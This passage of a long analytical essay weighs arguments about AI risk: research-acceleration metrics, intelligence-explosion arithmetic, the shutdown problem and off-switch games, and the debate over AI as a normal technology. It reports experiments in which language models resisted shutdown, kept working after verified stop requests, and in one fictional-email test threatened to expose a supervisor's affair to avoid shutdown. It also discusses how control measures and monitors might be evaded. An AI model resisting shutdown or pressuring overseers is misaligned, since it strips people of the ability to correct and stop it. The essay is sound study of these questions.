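Part of this gap comes from METR's definition of a skilled person. Its times are for good programmers in general, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times quicker. If OpenAI's researchers are ten times quicker, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's latest rate. If real work lagged behind the tests by a fixed amount, Naam's figures would delay the date by a year or two.

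Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict. If he is right, the lag gets longer every month, and projections based on the tests will become less and less accurate.

But OpenAI's figures also show rapid progress at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be getting much better at occasionally finishing hard jobs while improving more slowly at finishing easy ones reliably. That is still useful when someone can check the results quickly, because a researcher can set ten agents to work and keep the one correct answer, but it is much less useful when checking an answer takes as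 long as producing it.

A direct test of how well AI does AI research gave weaker results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and in about two years they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version that people had already optimised heavily. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR roughly estimates that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain, so people were still better value at larger budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the result may already be out of date.

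OpenAI also shows little sign of the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's own figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover overlapping periods and may not be strictly comparable. But OpenAI's researchers use AI agents very heavily, so if agents alone could double the rate of progress, it is odd that the effect is so much smaller there.

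### Whether language models are a dead end

Some sceptics think these trends will stop short of human level, whatever the doubling time, because they are trends in the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, says language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system that learns from text doesn't learn enough about the physical world to plan in it.

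He has also argued that a model that writes one word after another will accumulate errors. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 100-step answer comes out right 37% of the time and a 1,000-step answer almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the model can't notice a mistake and go back. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines and still succeeded, because a program could check each line and reject the bad ones.

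LeCun's argument about errors is strongest for tasks where nothing can check the work, and METR found that models did worst on much the same kind of task. Some errors are also hard or impossible to undo, such as a robot dropping a glass or a government signing a bad treaty.

Cal Newport reached a similar conclusion by looking at the industry. In a 2025 New Yorker article, he argued that companies were gaining less from making their models larger and had turned to tuning them for particular uses. He may have been right about size. But METR's horizon rose from about three hours to about 16 in the months after GPT-5 came out, so either larger models began to bring bigger gains again or the tuning was more powerful than he expected. Marcus thinks that much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters rather than the models themselves. If so, a language model by itself could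 be a dead end while the systems that companies build around it keep improving.

Even if LeCun is right, researchers might use language models to find whatever replaces those models. Language models can already write the code and run many of the experiments. But finding a new design also takes good ideas about what to try, and for now those come mostly from people. Infobae reports that one OpenAI researcher had no confidence this would last, though that is a guess rather than a measurement.

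### Whether progress would feed on itself

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas offer a less dramatic explanation of what METR found. According to Naam's summary, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much of the gain came from AI. If they are right, Anthropic may be going faster because it is using far more resources, as one would expect when returns are diminishing.

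This conflicts with METR's conclusion less than it seems to. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and companies can spend money on many other things, including AI agents. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. It is correct to count that both as extra spending and as AI speeding up research.

An intelligence explosion depends on r, the returns to research effort, measured here as the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Suppose that AI does all the research, the amount of hardware is fixed, and software twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips.

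Each doubling of quality then requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the machines supply effort twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and if r is 0.8, about 19% more.

| r | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
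|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 19% more | 25 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 11% less | 6 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 29% less | 3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, on whatever scale we use for quality. At r = 1.2 the model implies infinitely good software after about nine years, which is absurd, so r would have to fall eventually. An explosion could end after two doublings or after twenty, and we can't tell which from the condition on r.

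We can't tell from METR's finding whether r is above 1. Suppose a company's cumulative research effort used to double every two years and now doubles every year. Its software will improve twice as fast whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. The speed can also keep rising for a while when r is below 1, because each new model adds to the research effort by taking over tasks from people. The difference appears only once the machines have no more tasks to take over, when software doublings start to get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

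80,000 Hours describes a speed-up that could keep increasing, with two years of progress taking six months, then three months, then six weeks. Once machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the speed-up can keep increasing only if r stays above 1. METR found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, which is some evidence for a high r. But it said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

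The assumption of fixed hardware could mislead in either direction. Companies keep buying chips, which would speed up progress even if r were low. But research also needs chips for experiments, and if a thousand times as many machine researchers have to share the same number of experiments, most will spend their time waiting.

### Direction, speed and scale

Dan Williams thinks the people who worry most about AI are right about the direction of events but may be wrong about their speed and scale. Even the sceptics' figures support him on direction. Naam accepts that current systems are impressive, and in the data he relies on, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete doubled in seven months.

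The size of Anthropic's speed-up is much less certain. Progress that would have taken the company ten years at its old rate would take nearly eight if the true speed-up is 1.3 times, five if it is 2, and just over three if it is 3. The difference matters a lot for planning safety research, but even the smallest speed-up would bring that progress forward by about two years.

Scale is harder to assess because nobody has measured it. Models are improving fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and trends on those tasks can't show how good the models will become at others. If their judgment improves too, but later, then people like Yudkowsky will be roughly right about scale as well. If it doesn't, companies could have machines that prove theorems nobody understands and still need people to decide what the machines should work on.

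## Whether machines could be switched off or would have no reason to resist

Someone could expect superintelligence within a few years and still not worry about it. They might believe that we could switch the machines off, that machines won't try to survive or dominate unless somebody designs them to, or that anything so intelligent would understand what we meant.

### Switching it off

According to Russell, "We can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He replies that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. He compares the idea to saying that we can beat AlphaGo by "just putting stones on the right squares".

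The comparison with AlphaGo is limited. AlphaGo can beat nearly everyone at Go, but it can't stop someone in the room from unplugging it, because the plug isn't part of the game. Russell's argument therefore requires a machine that can protect its plug and has a reason to do so.

A superintelligence would, almost by definition, have the abilities needed to resist being switched off. Yann LeCun replies that even the cleverest machine is a physical object that people can attack, just as a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. That is true, but a program can run in many places at once, and AI agents have already broken into outside computers during tests. People would also have to notice that something was wrong, and they might then hesitate to stop a machine that ran their hospitals or earned its owner billions. The machine could therefore stay on even if it did nothing to protect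 itself.

### Staying on as a means to something else

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker says that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. LeCun says that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless we build one in. They are right that a machine need not have the drives that animals evolved.

The reply is that staying on is an instrumental goal, which means something worth seeking because it helps with almost any final goal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

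1. A capable machine chooses whatever it expects will best achieve its objective.
2. For almost any objective, it will achieve less if someone switches it off before it has finished.
3. A capable machine will know this.
4. So it will stop people from switching it off if it can do so cheaply, unless something in its objective counts against that.

Russell's example is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. If pressing the button carries no penalty, it raises the chance of coffee from 99% to 100%, so the best plan includes pressing it, even if the robot doesn't hate anyone or fear death.

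This answers the claim that somebody would have to build in a survival instinct. But it describes a machine with only one goal, and the "unless" in the conclusion allows many exceptions.

### The exchange of 2019

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in Scientific American that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, debated this with them on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

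LeCun said he understood the coffee robot argument but thought it belonged to a fantasy world in which people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He said cars without brakes would kill people too, but nobody would leave out the brakes. He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is a good reason to give machines short tasks, but some of the most valuable jobs, such as running a power grid or investing money, never end.

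LeCun mainly proposed that engineers put safeguards into the objective and add new ones as problems appear. Russell answered that Facebook had already given a very powerful system the wrong objective, maximising clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective. Both points are fair, but Facebook's software had no way to prevent that change. A more capable machine might be able to prevent one, and it would have the same reason to do so as to prevent a shutdown, which is that it would probably achieve less of its current objective afterwards. For example, a robot built to fetch coffee would probably fetch less of it if given a new objective.

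LeCun suggested that, as a last resort, people could build a second machine solely to neutralise dangerous ones. He thought it would always win because specialised machines beat general ones. Russell found this idea terrifying. Bengio took Russell's worry to be that these guard machines would be armed and might themselves have the wrong objectives.

They also disagreed about how strong instrumental goals would be. LeCun thought such goals were much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. This is weak evidence about machines, since solitary animals may have little to gain from dominating others.

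Zador made a better objection, which was that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate, so it will rarely be the best plan. In the coffee example, pressing the button is not worthwhile if its drawbacks outweigh 1% of the value of the coffee. Russell's example therefore doesn't show that real machines would attack anyone. But the risk of retaliation shrinks as the machine becomes more powerful. Zador himself suggested that an omnipotent robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell replied that he wants to avoid that too.

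Bengio thought the disagreement was about whether people can handle the remaining differences between a machine's values and ours. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell was not. If failure killed all eight billion people, a 0.1% chance of failure would mean eight million deaths on average. But neither side had estimated the probability of success.

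In *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, complains that the participants should have debated how probable it is, given what we believe about a machine's objective and surroundings, that seeking power is its best strategy or that it learns to seek power. Russell had shown that a simple machine could have a reason to resist, and LeCun that a careful designer could try to remove that reason. We can't tell from either claim how often machines would resist in practice.

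### What the argument still needs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an advanced machine may have many goals. Staying on may help with one goal but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. The argument that a machine would resist being switched off also has to apply when the machine's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, which would ruin many of the goals it might have. For example, a machine sent to fetch its owner's coffee would have a strong reason not to kill her to get it done if it cared about her even a little.

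A defender of the argument can fairly reply that this assumes the machine cares about people, which is the hard part. But the danger then depends on a failure of alignment. A machine's incentive to stay on is a reason to expect misaligned machines to be hard to stop, but not to expect machines to be misaligned.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to get a shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when this means giving up something else they value. One of these conditions, as Thorstad explains, is that the agent doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat things it finds on a walk but drops them when told to. A machine might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks.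 Thornley thinks training this preference into machines would be difficult, so the disagreement is again about how well training works.

### Whether a clever machine would know better

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people gave it would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replies that the machine may understand those problems, but if its goals leave out something people value, it has no reason to avoid harming that thing. A con artist also understands what his victims want, and uses this knowledge to rob them.

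Russell traces the point to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but we can't work out what to want by reason alone. Bostrom extends this to machines in his orthogonality thesis, claiming that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

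Russell says Hume refuted the idea that intelligence brings the right goals with it. That claim is a little too strong, because philosophers who follow Kant still think a fully rational being would recognise some moral duties. But a machine could be dangerous just by being good at planning, and nobody has shown that good planning requires recognising any duties.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, and engineers don't choose a machine's goals at random.

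### The off-switch game

Russell proposes a machine that tries to satisfy people's wishes but is unsure what they are. Such a machine may have a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average. If the robot asks first, and the human knows what is good for her, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −15. Asking is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. The robot will leave the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good, because it gains 4.5 by letting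 the human prevent the bad outcome.

The result depends on how confident the robot is and how often the human makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer equally often whether the action is good or bad:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a human who never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
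| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 70% confident should ask even someone who is wrong a third of the time, but one that is 99% confident should bypass someone who is wrong one time in fifty. If the robot is completely certain, it gains nothing by asking, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch.

Sometimes we want a machine to ignore attempts to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But it is right to ignore the toddler only because its confidence is justified. A machine that is certain and mistaken will reason the same way, and it will bypass people when they most need to stop it.

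A robot with no idea what people want is useless, so making it as uncertain as possible isn't a good solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty lowers the value the robot produces, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. If interrupting the human reduced it by more than 4.5, the robot in the first row would act without asking.

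A machine may have reason not to defer even to a human who never errs. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant called Rob who thinks an expensive hotel room is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if he hears her correctly. Booking without asking is better if Rob mishears her yes as no, or her no as yes, more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth adds that a machine designed to give special weight to the worst case may sometimes prefer not to learn what people want, because the evidence might mislead it.

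*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues, 2024) shows that the robot may also bypass the switch when it knows something the human doesn't. In the paper's example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and her assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All combinations are equally likely, and the woman and the assistant can't share what they know.

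| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because old code can do little harm and she would refuse it, if asked, on the system where it works. So even when both are perfectly rational and want the same thing, the best plan is sometimes for the assistant to act without asking her.

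If either the human or the machine could tell the other everything it knew, the better-informed one could safely decide. But a superintelligence might know far more than it could explain to anyone. The largest assumption in all these games is that the machine already wants what is good for the human, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 the testing organisation Palisade Research reported that some language models resisted shutdown. According to Thorstad, Palisade gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. It counted models as resisting if they still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

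Clearer instructions greatly reduced the rate at which models resisted shutdown. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind counted any response other than immediately going ahead with the shutdown as non-compliance, which is a stricter test than Palisade's:

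| Condition | How often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the maths was finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, so even where Gemini always complied, its true rate of resistance could be as high as about three in a thousand. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clearer instructions. Google DeepMind concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction took priority, and that the experiment gave little evidence of a survival drive, but it didn't claim that the same wording would work everywhere.

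One commenter objected that a model resisting shutdown to finish its task is still reasoning instrumentally, and merely gives more weight to explicit instructions. Another replied that this shows something narrower than a general tendency to seek survival. The results fit Russell's argument quite well, because his coffee robot doesn't have survival as a goal either, and has no reason to resist once its task is finished. They also support LeCun, because a clear instruction was enough to remove the behaviour. But an instruction helps less if the designers don't foresee the situation in which the machine will need it.

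### The follow-up in 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much broader test on seven newer models. The researchers inserted requests to stop into recorded software jobs and let the models check a digital signature to see whether each request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of jobs. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

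This is encouraging, because two of the most capable models were among the most obedient. But according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals. Their finding came from answers to questionnaires, and companies have since had time to train their models differently.

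Some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one shutdown request but asked to postpone it because its finished work was "unsubmitted". When it received a different message telling it to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget, it decided to hurry and apply the fix before the budget ran out. These stated reasons may not be the real causes of its behavior, but they resemble the coffee robot's reason for resisting shutdown.

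When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's rate of non-compliance on one set of jobs rose from 0% to 23%. This isn't necessarily a fault, since anyone could have written the unsigned shutdown requests. In another test, they hid fake shutdown requests in files the models had to read. Fable 5 stopped for only 1 of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. A good off switch therefore needs a reliable way to prove who is using it, so that the machine neither ignores its owner nor stops for a saboteur.

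The 2026 test covered only what models do after they receive a shutdown request. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. If he had given in, nobody would have sent a shutdown request, and the model would have counted as fully obedient under the 2026 test.

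## Whether problems can be fixed as they appear

In 2025, most of the language models that had resisted shutdown stopped doing so when given clearer instructions. Engineers usually deal with faults this way, by finding them, changing something and testing again. So someone could agree that superintelligent machines would be dangerous if nobody did anything, and still expect ordinary engineering and regulation to manage the danger, as they mostly have with steam boilers, cars and aircraft.

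### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that doing so requires neither scientific breakthroughs nor drastic policies. They still consider AI important, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

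Their argument starts from how slowly technology spreads. After researchers invent a method, such as the language model, companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

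AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators demand more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect dangerous faults to show up while a system still has little responsibility. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would be sent back for repair long before anyone let it run a factory.

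Waiting for problems to appear wouldn't catch a system that behaved well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Some who favor fixing problems as they appear call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use AI to help detect it.

They also doubt that alignment can provide most of the protection against harm. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, so a filter at the receiving end is better protection. Misaligned systems call for similar precautions. Their operators can give them only the access they need, monitor them, make their actions reversible and have a simpler, more reliable system check them. For example, an accounting program that can pay only invoices under $1,000, with each payment delayed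 by a day, can't bankrupt the firm overnight even if it is misaligned.

They recommend that governments build resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from failures that nobody can predict in detail. Better computer security, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would help whether or not superintelligence is coming. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because such limits get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and leave everyone relying on a single safeguard. They admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging openly available models, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

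The case depends on two claims that are easy to miss, that the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it and that AI will never be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. The essay also leaves out military AI, where governments may be most tempted to hurry.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

In a 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, determine how quickly AI is adopted. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Another found that the share of lawyers using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took it down, and millions of people kept using it after it came back.

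These figures show that people won't always wait for their institutions' approval before using AI. They don't refute the claim that AI takes over dangerous decisions slowly, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion is still making the decision.

The reply's most important example is the AI companies. They face little regulation and know how to install their own software, so they can use AI to build better AI before the rest of the economy has adopted it. By August 2026, Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. If that process produced a superintelligence, it would do so before hospitals and banks had a chance to find its faults.

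The AI Futures Project agrees that control without alignment is useful while machines are near the human level, because it gives people more time. It doubts that the same methods would contain a superintelligence. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Anyone up against Mossad also has to worry about whether their own staff are loyal. Similarly, anyone using machines to guard a dangerous system has to worry about whether the guards are aligned, because misaligned guards might strike a deal with it.

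The analogy with Mossad slightly overstates how powerful an AI would be at first. Mossad has money, staff and a country behind it, while a program in a data centre starts with whatever its owner gives it. How long the program stayed that weak would depend on how good it was at getting more resources.

The two sides also disagree about how to treat a risk that may turn out to be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in this sense. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would. They treat nuclear war differently, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war are guesswork too. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050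 ran from 16% to 40%.

The asteroid is a good example for the worried side because astronomers responded to a 2% chance of impact by observing it more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research into AI's risks, so the disagreement here is mainly about whether a speculative risk can justify restricting what people build.

### The rejoinder and the common ground

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Scott Alexander's reply point by point because they thought he had misunderstood the disagreement. He had treated recursive self-improvement as central. They think it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, which can't remove them by improving its own design.

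They added that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That was a confident claim, given that nobody had yet tried to control a machine smarter than the people overseeing it.

In November 2025 both camps signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their framework would have failed if AI as capable as top humans at virtually everything arrived within a decade. The two camps still disagreed about whether other controls would keep working on machines much smarter than people.

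The reassuring view assumes that people will take precautions. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have done little of what resilience requires. They blame this partly on the difficulty of getting many American government agencies to work together. They also point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing harm. An AI agent that attacks on its own wouldn't have to wait either.

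### Safety culture

Steven Pinker thinks warnings about AI are out of place because he trusts the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with any serious danger. Russell replies that this culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. He adds that a safety culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, so Pinker is relying on people who give the kind of warnings he objects to.

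Russell is right about that, but a defender of Pinker could accept the correction and still be optimistic. Airlines became very safe because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed what they found. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example from self-driving cars, where Cruise and Uber were less careful than Waymo and lost out to it.

But blame was easy to assign in those cases, and the companies suffered for their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast those cases with social media, where researchers still argue about what the harms are and the companies have had less reason to change. Fear of losing customers is also a weak deterrent against building a dangerous superintelligence, because it could kill everyone.

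Pointing out a fault doesn't always get it fixed, either. Soviet engineers learned in 1983 that lowering the control rods in Chernobyl-type reactors could briefly increase the power. They still hadn't corrected the design when the Chernobyl reactor exploded three years later. Disasters like this also slowed the growth of nuclear power. According to Russell, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year from 1991 to 2010 as in the years just before Chernobyl.

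### Checkpoints

Pinker's shorter answer to the threat of an all-powerful malevolent computer is "don't build one". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, treat this as the simplest version of what they call the checkpoints argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have terrible weapons and fail to switch it off. They could prevent the disaster at any of these points.

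People may fail to stop a danger even when they have several chances. Suppose there are five checkpoints, and people have an independent 50% chance of stopping the danger at each. The chance that they fail at all five is only about 3%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the machine fools everyone, so that nobody intervenes at any checkpoint. Then the chance of failing rises to about 13%, and adding more checkpoints cannot bring it below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's layers of protection have the same weakness if one mistake could get through all of them.

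Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once the machine exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and leave copies of itself in many places. They may be dismissing checkpoints a little too quickly, since money and stolen passwords don't make computer chips, and the machine might depend on human workers for years. Blake Richards and colleagues, whose version of this argument they examine, conclude that this dependence would give the machine a reason to keep us alive. But it might simply pay the workers it needs, without leaving them in charge.

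The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build the system. Swoboda and colleagues think this one is more promising, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in advance, since new models often have abilities their developers didn't predict. Rival companies would also have to agree to stop. No leading company joined the six-month pause that campaigners asked for in 2023, though two paused some of their work for weeks in 2026.

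### Merging with the machines

Another suggestion is that people could merge with the machines instead of trying to control them. The reasoning is that a superintelligence would share our values if it were an extension of our brains. Elon Musk co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink partly for this reason.

In his TED talk, Harris replies that people normally settle whether a technology is safe before putting it inside their heads. He also thinks building a superintelligence would probably be easier than building one and also completing the neuroscience needed to connect it to a mind, so companies in a race would do the easier thing first.

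Progress so far supports him. Neuralink's first patient, a paralysed man who received his implant in January 2024, could move a computer cursor by thinking. This was a great help to him, but it is a long way from sharing thoughts with a machine. Within weeks, some of the implant's threads had pulled out of his brain. Meanwhile, language models improved enormously without being connected to human brains.

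Even a perfect connection between a person and a machine might not help much. If the machine did nearly all the thinking, the person would mainly supply wishes, and getting the machine to understand and act on them would still be the alignment problem. Merging would also do nothing about a superintelligence that somebody else had built separately.

### Whether the first failure could be the last

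Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, reject the comparison with cars and aircraft. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people can study and correct a machine only while it is too weak to defeat them. The methods people develop during that time have to work the first time they are used on a machine strong enough to defeat them, because if the methods fail, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

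The comparison with a space probe is useful partly because some probes can be repaired after launch. When Voyager 1 began sending back unreadable data in 2023, engineers fixed it by radio from about 24 billion kilometres away, which was possible because the probe still received their commands. A failure is final only if it destroys the means of repair. So Yudkowsky and Soares have to claim both that a superintelligence would want something incompatible with human survival and that it could stop people from correcting it.

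People who doubt that problems can be fixed as they appear don't have to claim that superintelligence would arrive overnight. The AI Futures Project says its model contains no sudden jumps, only very fast growth, and compares this to the face of Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. It still wants people to prepare for a world with "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk. Whether people can fix problems in time depends on how many dangerous but survivable systems come before the first one that could do irreversible harm, and how long people have to learn from them.

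A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the first AI system that could cause a serious but survivable failure scores 10 on a scale of ability, and the first that could end civilisation scores 100 or more. A new generation arrives every four months. Each generation that scores below 100 has an independent 30% chance of failing as soon as it appears in a way that makes the danger clear. Fixing the problem then takes a year.

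| Ability of each generation, compared with the last | Generations before the deadly one | Chance of at least one clear warning | Chance of a warning early enough to fix the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 9 | 96% | 92% |
| 2 times | 4 | 76% | 51% |
| 5 times | 2 | 51% | 0% |
| 10 times | 1 | 30% | 0% |

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works quite well when ability rises in small steps. When it rises fivefold with each generation, people have about an even chance of getting a warning, but the warning always comes too late. If they slowed releases to one generation a year, every warning in the table would arrive in time.

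The calculation makes two generous assumptions. It assumes that every generation is equally likely to give a warning, although stronger systems may be better at hiding their faults. It also assumes that a repair made on a weaker system will hold on a stronger one, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. If the repair had only an 80% chance of holding, the 92% would fall to 73%.

But the calculation leaves out help from other AI systems. If several companies had systems of similar ability and some were aligned, the aligned systems might be able to contain a misaligned one. The AI Futures Project accepts that this defence may be possible, but worries that all the systems will be misaligned if alignment is hard. The one-chance argument is therefore strongest if one system gets far ahead of the others, or if every company makes the same mistake.

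### Two failures in 2026

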